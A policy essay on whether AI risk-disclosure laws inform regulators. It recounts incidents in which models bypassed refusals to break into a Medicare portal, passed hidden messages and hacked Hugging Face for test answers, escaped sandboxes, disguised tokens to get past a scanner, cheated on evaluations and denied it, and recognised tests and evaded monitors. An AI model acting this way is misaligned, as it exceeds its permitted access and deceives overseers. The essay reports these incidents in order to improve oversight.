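*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that legislators favor compulsory disclosure far too much because it looks cheap and offends few people. For it to work, legislators have to ask for the right information, companies have to provide it clearly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and act on it. A failure at any step makes the document useless. Legislators then tend to demand more disclosure, which makes the documents longer, so even fewer people read them.

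Their case is strongest for documents aimed at ordinary consumers. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read very little of it.

Frontier risk reports can be useful even if ordinary customers don't read them. A security blogger read the 186 pages Anthropic published and told others about the classifier gap, and a few such readers may be enough. But the critique still applies to the first two steps, because a legislature can ask for unimportant information and a developer can make the important information hard to find.

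How information reaches people also matters. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. A federal rule required all of them to write yearly reports on water quality, but only larger suppliers had to mail the reports to their customers. After the rule, the suppliers that had to mail reports reduced their total violations of drinking water standards by an estimated 30% to 44%. Presumably they didn't want to send bad news to every household, whether or not the households read it.

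### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

Even if system cards from 2026 are fuller than those from 2025, supporters of SB 53 would have trouble proving that the law was the cause, because so much else changed in the same period.

The effect of any one law is hard to isolate because the same few companies are subject to several. OpenAI and Google have to follow both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. South Korea's law took effect in the same month as SB 53, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. If a company writes one system card for all of them, researchers might credit SB 53 with a passage the company added to comply with the EU's Act. Developers also prepare early. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework before SB 53 applied, so comparing reports from before and after that date would miss some of the law's effect.

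The models have also changed. Developers have more to report about a model that can break into corporate networks than about one that can't, so reports would probably have become longer without any law. A longer report can also be less open, if it covers a smaller share of the risks. Public attention rose sharply after the break-ins of summer 2026, and companies that expected questions from reporters, legislators and prospective shareholders had their own reasons to publish more.

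A control group would help. Suppose graders applied SaferAI's 65 criteria again in 2027 and found that the average score had risen from 20% to 35% for companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, and from 15% to 25% for companies below it. The smaller companies' ten-point gain would be an estimate of how much the larger ones would have improved anyway, so only the remaining five points could be credited to the duties that apply to large developers. This method can give a persuasive answer when there are 517 water suppliers, but with five large AI developers, one company that rewrote its framework and gained 25 points would account for the whole difference.

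Another comparison is between Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, and its American rivals, most of which signed. But the AI Act still binds Meta, and a company that refuses to sign probably differs from those that sign in other ways that also affect how it reports.

### A comparison that would settle it

Because there are few companies to study, researchers can compare individual pieces of information instead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in the risk assessment, for example, but not how many hours those outsiders had with the model. Graders could look for both required and optional items in every system card from 2024 to 2027, without knowing the card's date or which items the law covers. Public attention and stronger models should make both kinds more common. If only the required items became much more common, the law would be the most likely cause.

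That would still only measure how much developers write. Measuring whether they report fully requires comparing the reports with what the companies knew, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August report. An evaluator would pick a random sample of models, including some from before the laws, and read the internal test results, the objections that staff raised and the drafts that executives saw. The evaluator would count how many of the serious findings appeared in the published report and how many reached the government. If the share rose from four in ten before the law to eight in ten afterward, with no similar rise for companies or findings outside the law, the legal duty would have made reporting fuller. If the share stayed at four in ten while the reports doubled in length, the critics of disclosure would be right.

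No disclosure law currently gives researchers that access, but a regulator could study part of the question with its own powers. New York's office can add to what developers must report. It could introduce new questions in stages, choosing at random which questions apply to which models first, and compare the answers with what developers had volunteered on the same subjects. Six developers with four models each and ten questions would give it 240 comparisons instead of six, although these would provide less evidence than 240 independent comparisons because answers from the same company would resemble one another.

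## What a report written before release can miss

A developer can report everything it knows at release and still leave officials badly informed. It may have finished its tests before anyone gave the model the tools that customers will use. Some of the dangers may also have passed before release. The two best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved models that were never meant for sale.

### The Medicare portal

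In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model on research questions of the kind users might ask. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to rely on published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up figures from the national health insurance scheme.

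Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site refused some of the model's requests and that the model found a way around the refusals. It could run commands on the server through the public query page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that government systems had failed to detect the break-in.

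OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face intrusion in July led the company to review billions of earlier training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message after about 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

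Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Suppose Larch broke into a similar portal on 10 February 2027, in its last weeks of training, and its developer and the government took exactly as long to respond.

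| Event | OpenAI's model, 2026 | Days after the break-in | Larch, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 0 | 10 February |
| The developer has recorded it | 12 August | 54 | 5 April |
| The developer emails the agency | 10 September | 83 | 4 May |
| The prime minister's office hears | 19 September | 92 | 13 May |
| Public release, with a risk report | Never planned | 131 | 21 June |

A report due at Larch's release would have arrived more than four months too late to prevent the break-in, and seven weeks after the agency received the email. A report due when internal use began on 15 March wouldn't have mentioned the break-in, because the developer didn't yet know about it. OpenAI's actual model was "not intended for public release", according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), so it would never have needed a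 release report.

A deadline for incident reports would have helped a little. If OpenAI had had to report within five days of 12 August, as the EU code requires for serious cybersecurity breaches, Australia would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September, taking 24 days off the 83-day delay. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in.

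### When the test is the danger

The Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to learn what they could do. Copies of the models working on separate tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

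In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was, and the hacking tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

A law that requires more testing before release will therefore require more of these dangerous tests, some of them outside the developer's control. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of one of AISI's cyber tests. A government that makes such tests compulsory needs rules on how evaluators isolate the models, whom they notify if one escapes, and when they must stop a test.

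Developers haven't agreed on what they should disclose about these early stages. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Their activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which researchers took as a sign that employees had found out. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after a Reuters story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company then said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behavior during training, evaluation and deployment.

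### Reports on internal use

Larch's developer used the model for its own research for 14 weeks before release. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should report regularly on such internal use, whether or not they plan a release.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of computing power used to run internal models | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own research |
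| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems people review | Rivals learn trade secrets; evidence of weak oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid the safeguards |
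| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it plans to respond to worrying behavior | Staff may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose; a company may excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. This protects trade secrets well, but it does less to address the worry that staff will stop looking for problems, because a regulator that reads an unfavorable finding can do more to the company than a newspaper can. The limits an Australian committee recommended on the use of volunteered information could reduce that worry.

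OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives good evidence that a report written before release can miss risks. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, staff saw failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one case, instructions on a public website conflicted with the staff's, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its results on that site. In another, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. A risk report finished before the internal use began couldn't have included any of this.

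However, rules that cover only internal use might not have covered the Medicare model. Charnock and colleagues define internal use as privileged work that a model does for the company, such as writing its training code or generating data for later models. The Medicare model was answering practice questions as part of its own training. A government that wants reports on both kinds of model would need a law that also covers training and testing.

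Outsiders would also struggle to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic, because a record can embarrass a company only if somebody finds out what happened, and Australia found out about the break-in from OpenAI itself. Checks by people with inside access, such as METR's reviews at Anthropic, would be a stronger reason to trust the reports.

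### Why test results can mislead

Even if Larch's developer waits until every test is complete and reports all the results accurately, those results may be a poor guide to how Larch will behave with customers. One reason is that a model can recognize a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

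A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and evaluators can then greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose Larch takes a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of the tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.14%, a seventh of the real one. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

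Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to learn whether it suspects it is being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, adds that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. A future model might recognize a test without writing anything about it, and a report that found no signs of suspicion would then be weak evidence that it had not.

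Developers often cite monitoring as a reason why the remaining risk is acceptable. AISI put models in simulated sandboxes and told a monitor to watch only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI had switched off the model's normal safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A developer that relied on evidence about monitoring from an older model could make a promise in June that was already out of date for Larch.

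Tests can also understate what a model can do. A result shows what the model managed with a certain amount of time, computing power and help, and someone with more of each may get further. In the Hugging Face case, the agents that drove the intrusion used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. Evaluators with a small budget might have run the same model on the same tasks and seen nothing alarming. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are making this work harder for researchers.

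Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterward, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. If Larch solved 60 of 100 hacking problems but found 20 of the answers online, a report that credited it with all 60 would overstate its hacking skill and miss its willingness to break rules.

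Some models also help to build the tests they take. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them, and that a misaligned model could use that role to sabotage its own evaluation. The paper doesn't say that either model did so.

The tests are still useful despite these problems. If Larch helps a tester plan a pathogen even though it suspects it is being tested, that is strong evidence that it would help a stranger. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety, so a government should be careful about treating one as permission to release the model. The tests also become more realistic once developers have seen how people use a model, as OpenAI found when it turned failures from internal use into new tests. But a developer can't include that evidence in a report it finishes before anyone uses the model.

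### Changes after release

Larch's parameters might stay the same for a year while the product changes. In June, when the developer writes its report, Larch answers questions in a chat window. In August the developer lets Larch browse the web and send email, and in September it lets Larch work alone for 12 hours instead of one. In October it loosens a filter that was blocking too many chemistry students. By then the June report describes a combination of model, tools and safeguards that no customer is using.

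Changes that each look too small to report can still add risk. A model that can describe a cyberattack becomes more dangerous when it can also carry out the steps, and a filter that blocks one dangerous answer may miss a harmful plan spread over 12 hours of work. Safeguards change too. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitoring for the long-running model conservative, and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. The company believes this didn't weaken the safeguards, but someone who had only the original report couldn't check.

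A danger discovered after release does more harm when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose that on 21 July, a month after release, a researcher finds a simple trick that makes Larch explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Customers reach Larch through the company's servers, so the developer can change the filter for everyone that evening or switch the model off, which limits the public's exposure to a month.

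If the developer had published Larch's parameters, people could go on running their copies for years without the company's filters or monitoring. They could also retrain the model so that it no longer refused requests. The developer could release a safer version, but the people it most needed to reach would have no reason to install it. A public warning would tell everyone with an old copy what to try. An updated report would help hospitals and laboratories prepare, but the developer couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

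Open release also has safety advantages. Any researcher can test a downloaded model without asking permission, so outsiders may find the trick sooner. And if people can already download an equally capable model, another one adds less danger. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so this second argument will apply to more and more models. But it doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, which is the one a government most needs to hear about in advance.

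A government could therefore set an earlier deadline for open-weight models than for online ones. The developer might offer Larch online in June and publish the parameters in September, after three months of watching how people misused it. Researchers and small businesses would have to wait those three months for a model they could run on their own machines. The delay would most hurt a company that competes by giving its models away, and its online service might be too small for it to learn much about misuse.

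### What it would cost to close the gaps

An incident-reporting duty would cover events at any stage, including training. Boston 25 News reports that Australia plans to require rapid notice of "misaligned behavior". OpenAI and Anthropic both told the country's parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. Such a duty also needs to require companies to look for incidents, because a company that never checks its training runs won't find any to report.

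Reviewing models' past activity can be expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review that used about 7,000 specialized chips, and it had notified more than 100 organizations. That is about $15 million a month, more than a third of the monthly revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. But a smaller company would have far fewer records to search, and monitoring models during training should cost less than reconstructing their activity months later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

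Fast notices will also contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement later that month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information, and he is probably right, since an agency can start repairing a server before it knows everything that happened. But a law would have to let companies correct an honest first notice without a penalty, because punishing every early error would give them a reason to wait.

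If developers had to update their reports after material changes, the updates would cover new tools and weaker filters. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report on internal models whenever their use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. If Larch changed significantly every three weeks, its developer would write eight updates in the six months after release, compared with two on a 90-day schedule. Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent changes could make companies rush their reports. They mention a proposal to make the length of each update depend on how much the risk has grown, so that a company could confirm in one page that little had changed.

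Under an update rule, the developer will also be the one who decides, at first, what counts as a material change. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce because officials can see when a report is late. An update rule could also delay repairs. If Larch's developer had to file a report before fixing a broken filter, the filter would stay broken while staff wrote the report. A sensible rule would let companies strengthen safeguards immediately and report afterward, but require the report first when they weaken a safeguard or add a powerful tool.

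Of these changes, only an earlier deadline, at the start of internal use or even of training, could have let officials question OpenAI before the Medicare break-in. At that stage a developer can't say much about what the model will be able to do, but it can say whether the model will have live internet access, who is watching it, and how quickly someone could stop it. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and given its models stored copies of web pages instead. If officials had asked about internet access in May 2026, OpenAI might have made that change a month before the break-in, though it might also have sincerely replied that its safeguards were good enough.

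An earlier deadline would require more reports on models that never reach the public. A company that trains ten experimental models for every one it sells would write ten reports for one product, and in each it would have to disclose to officials something about its research plans that a rival would like to know. The company could instead write one report on how it contains all its training runs and update it every quarter. This would take less work and would cover experimental models like the one that entered the Medicare portal, but officials would still need a separate report to learn what Larch could do.

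## Whether a regulator could read and act on the reports

Few governments employ many experts who can judge a frontier developer's evidence, and a regulator without any would have to accept the developer's conclusions. How many experts a regulator needs depends mostly on how much it does with each report.

### What officials would do with a report

Suppose Larch's developer sends its full report to a British regulator. An official first checks that the report covers every risk the law lists, describes the version customers will use, and includes the outside evaluators' findings. This check takes a few days and requires little knowledge of AI.

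Questioning the evidence takes more of both. For example, OpenAI reports that when tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A specialist would ask who wrote the prompts and how many attempts each attacker had. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get through at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and the company can ban them, so the specialist would need details of the test as well as the percentage.

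For the most important claims, the regulator would want to repeat the tests. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Officials couldn't have learned that by reading the company's description of its safeguards.

The regulator then has to decide whether the report is late, incomplete or misleading and, if it can stop releases, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may challenge either decision in court, where the regulator would have to show which version it tested, how it tested it, and why the result justified the order. A company with billions of dollars at stake can hire experts to find mistakes, so the regulator's staff would need to keep careful records from the first day.

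### The bodies that exist

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it a research and development budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for 2026–27, £9 million less than the year before (DSIT, 2026). AISI itself has put its funding at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff.

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million, but that he thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

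| Body | Money and staff | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million for research and development; more than 100 technical staff | None | By agreement |
| CAISSI | $10 million; less than a third of AISI's staff | None | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget; more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models | Can demand documents; the Commission can fine developers and require them to withdraw a model | Can require it |
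| California's Office of Emergency Services | Part of the state government; mainly handles disasters | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries; the attorney general enforces the law | None under SB 53 |
| New York's new office | Developers pay its costs; a $55 million university research center will help | Can write rules and require more information; the attorney general enforces the law | None automatically |

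AISI has the technical staff but no powers. Of the five bodies, only the EU's office has both legal powers and a right of access.

Expertise also has little effect if decision-makers ignore it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked the model in June, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The same month, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The center has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money. A law could reduce the risk of softened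 findings by giving the head of a regulator a fixed term and requiring the regulator to publish its findings.

### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test. They show how much a capable public body can find out, and how a small mistake can limit what it can conclude. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted way in.

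The models had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers, starting with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that goal, so they had to study the systems, devise experiments and build their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

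AISI had misconfigured a router in the test, which let the models make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This means the test measured what the models could do from inside the network, which is easier than starting from outside. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI disclosed the error and will test both starting positions in the next version.

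AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human partner could improve the models' results.

The test result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-protected network cheaply and without help once it is inside. If a British regulator had used the result to ban the model, OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed to the router and the missing defenders, and a judge might have found the ban excessive. The result would support a narrower order requiring OpenAI to keep its hacking safeguards on and to control who can use versions without them. The government could also act without an order. The NCSC responded to the result by advising organizations to take outdated systems offline and to treat cyber-risk analyses from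 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Timing is a bigger problem for a rule tied to release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, more than two months before AISI published these results, but AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. A regulator with a few weeks to review a model can use only the tests it already has, so it needs harder tests ready before the current ones become too easy.

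A regulator also needs somewhere safe to run tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in one AISI hacking evaluation on 28 July, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. A day later, according to CyberScoop, a configuration error at Irregular, a private evaluator, gave OpenAI models internet access, and they attacked a real domain that they had mistaken for part of the test. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection.

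### How many people would it take?

By a rough calculation, a regulator would need about 18 specialists to review the reports. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. A legal duty would also cover models that developers never sent to AISI and substantially modified versions of older ones, so the calculation assumes 24 reports a year. It allows 30 specialist-weeks for a full review: one to check that the report is complete, six to question the evidence, 18 to repeat the key tests, and five to reach a decision and prepare to defend it. It also assumes that each specialist has 40 weeks a year for this work after leave and training.

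Full reviews of all 24 reports would take 720 specialist-weeks, enough work for 18 people. But the reports won't arrive evenly, because rivals often release models within weeks of one another. If the law gives the regulator four weeks for each review, one report needs seven or eight people, and six arriving together need 45.

The regulator could instead fully review only the six highest-risk reports and spend three specialist-weeks on each of the other 18. Suppose two of the six reports in the busy month needed a full review.

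| | Every report gets a full review | Only the six highest-risk reports do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist-weeks a year | 720 | 234 |
| Staff needed if the work is spread evenly | 18 | 6 |
| Staff needed if six reports arrive together | 45 | 18 |

Selective review needs far fewer people, but the regulator would have to choose the six reports for full review mainly on the basis of what developers had written. A developer that had overlooked a danger, or played it down, would probably get the short review. The regulator could reduce this risk by picking two of the other 18 reports at random for a full review, which would add 54 specialist-weeks a year. Reviewing three updates a year on each model, at one specialist-week per update, would add another 72.

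Building new tests could take more staff time than reading the reports. If eight people worked on Zero Energy for its five months, it took about 170 specialist-weeks. Two new tests of that size every year would take 340, more than all the selective reviews. Reviews, random checks, updates and new tests would then total 700 specialist-weeks a year, or about 18 people. The busy month requires the same number, so the same staff could build tests in quiet months and review reports in busy ones.

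Eighteen people would be less than a fifth of AISI's technical staff but more than half of the American center's. Britain could therefore do the work, though AISI would have to give up some research or hire more people. A government starting from nothing would probably need several years to build such a team.

A longer review window reduces the number of staff the regulator needs, but it makes the report due earlier, when less evidence is available. With a two-week window, Larch's developer could send its report on 7 June, but the regulator would need 15 people on Larch alone. With four weeks, the regulator would need half as many, but the report would be due on 24 May, four days before the outside evaluators finished.

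Computing costs are harder to predict. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs of Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, which is little for a regulator. But AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that saved money on computing could therefore miss a danger.

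### Pay, security clearance and fees

If each specialist cost £200,000 a year including overheads, 18 would cost £3.6 million, or 6% of AISI's research budget. Recruiting them is harder than paying for them, because they can earn more at the companies they would be checking. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that this makes recruitment difficult, and suggested that experts could join government for temporary "tours of duty".

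Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has recruited well despite offering less than the private sector. One of its red teams is led by a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People may accept lower pay for work they consider important, especially if they can publish it. A job reading compliance documents might attract fewer of them, so a regulator has a practical reason to let its staff do research too.

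Specialists on temporary appointments bring current knowledge, but one who expects to work for Larch's developer next year has a reason to review its report leniently. The regulator can prohibit staff from owning shares in developers and from joining a company soon after reviewing its models. If the ban on joining lasts too long, good candidates may not apply.

Security clearance slows recruitment because the checks can take months. British clearance for secret material also usually requires several years of residence in the country, which rules out many foreign experts. Only some of the work needs clearance. A specialist who compares Larch's answers about nerve agents with classified files must have it, but someone who checks the report's statistics may not need it.

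Developers could fund an AI regulator through fees, as Britain already does with other regulators. DSIT expects about £231 million in 2026–27 from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and about £121 million in fees from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. If an AI regulator spent £20 million a year on staff, secure computers, new tests and lawyers, an equal split among six developers would cost each about £3.3 million. That is about 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, but nearly 0.9% for one earning $500 million, so it would be fairer to base the fee on revenue.

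Fees on developers would also protect the regulator from some spending cuts. Developers would have no more influence over the regulator than any other taxpayer, provided the law set the fee and a company couldn't withhold it after an unfavorable decision.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI, proposes making AISI the regulator. The main reason is that few people can do this work, and AISI already employs many of them. A new body would have to compete with AISI for staff, or ask it to do the testing and then spend time checking the results. With legal powers, AISI could also demand a model that a developer refused to provide, as Anthropic did in September.

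The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator would make it easier for developers to keep confiding in AISI. Larch's developer might show AISI an unfinished safeguard in April and ask for help breaking it. If AISI could block the release because of what it found, the company's lawyers would probably tell it to wait until the safeguard looked better, and the weakness might stay in the model longer.

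This cooperation has produced results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American center found. AISI may have found more because it has more staff, and the American center may have reported some findings in secret. Either way, the companies gave AISI enough access to find weaknesses and publicly acknowledged its work.

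Keeping AISI separate from the regulator won't protect its relationship with developers if they expect it to pass everything on. The June order against Anthropic may already have made developers warier of the American center, which, like AISI, had no regulatory powers.

American aviation has a precedent for a partial separation. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons with the aviation regulator. The regulator generally doesn't use these reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. But only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. If AISI told a regulator about an unusual weakness in an unreleased model, the regulator could probably guess which company had built the model.

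AISI could instead follow a published rule that required it to tell the regulator about specified severe dangers and keep everything else confidential. For example, it would have to report that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon if the developer hadn't fixed the problem within two weeks. The regulator would have its own legal right of access to the developer's report and the model, so it wouldn't depend on what AISI had learned in confidence. This would duplicate some work, but less than building a second AISI would, because the regulator could employ people to read and question reports and hire AISI for particular tests.

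Parliament could also give AISI a permanent legal basis without making it a regulator. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government once said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. Such a law could protect AISI's independence and give it a right of access to models, while another body kept the power to punish developers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister emphasized the institute's scientific research.

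### Outside evaluators and who pays them

Private evaluators could do much of the testing. For example, Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could start from such results if it trusted the evaluator and could see how the evaluator ran the tests.

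California is setting up a way to identify trustworthy outside evaluators of AI, under two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations", which must have the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. AB 1405 requires the same agency to create a registry of AI auditors, who should be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

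These laws may come too late for Larch, because its developer could release it in June 2027, before the agency had designated anyone. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, so demand for it might come from cautious customers or from the audits Illinois requires.

Britain could build a similar system around AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help define what evaluators of critical systems must be able to do, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which already checks testing laboratories in other fields, certify the firms that can do it. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would make it cheaper for new firms to start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, so certification would have to take little of the staff's time.

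Certification wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that verifiers would face under the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator that Larch's developer chose and paid could please its client without lying, by running fewer difficult tests or describing a worrying result as uncertain.

Researchers have tested a remedy for this problem in another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and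 the factories reduced their pollution.

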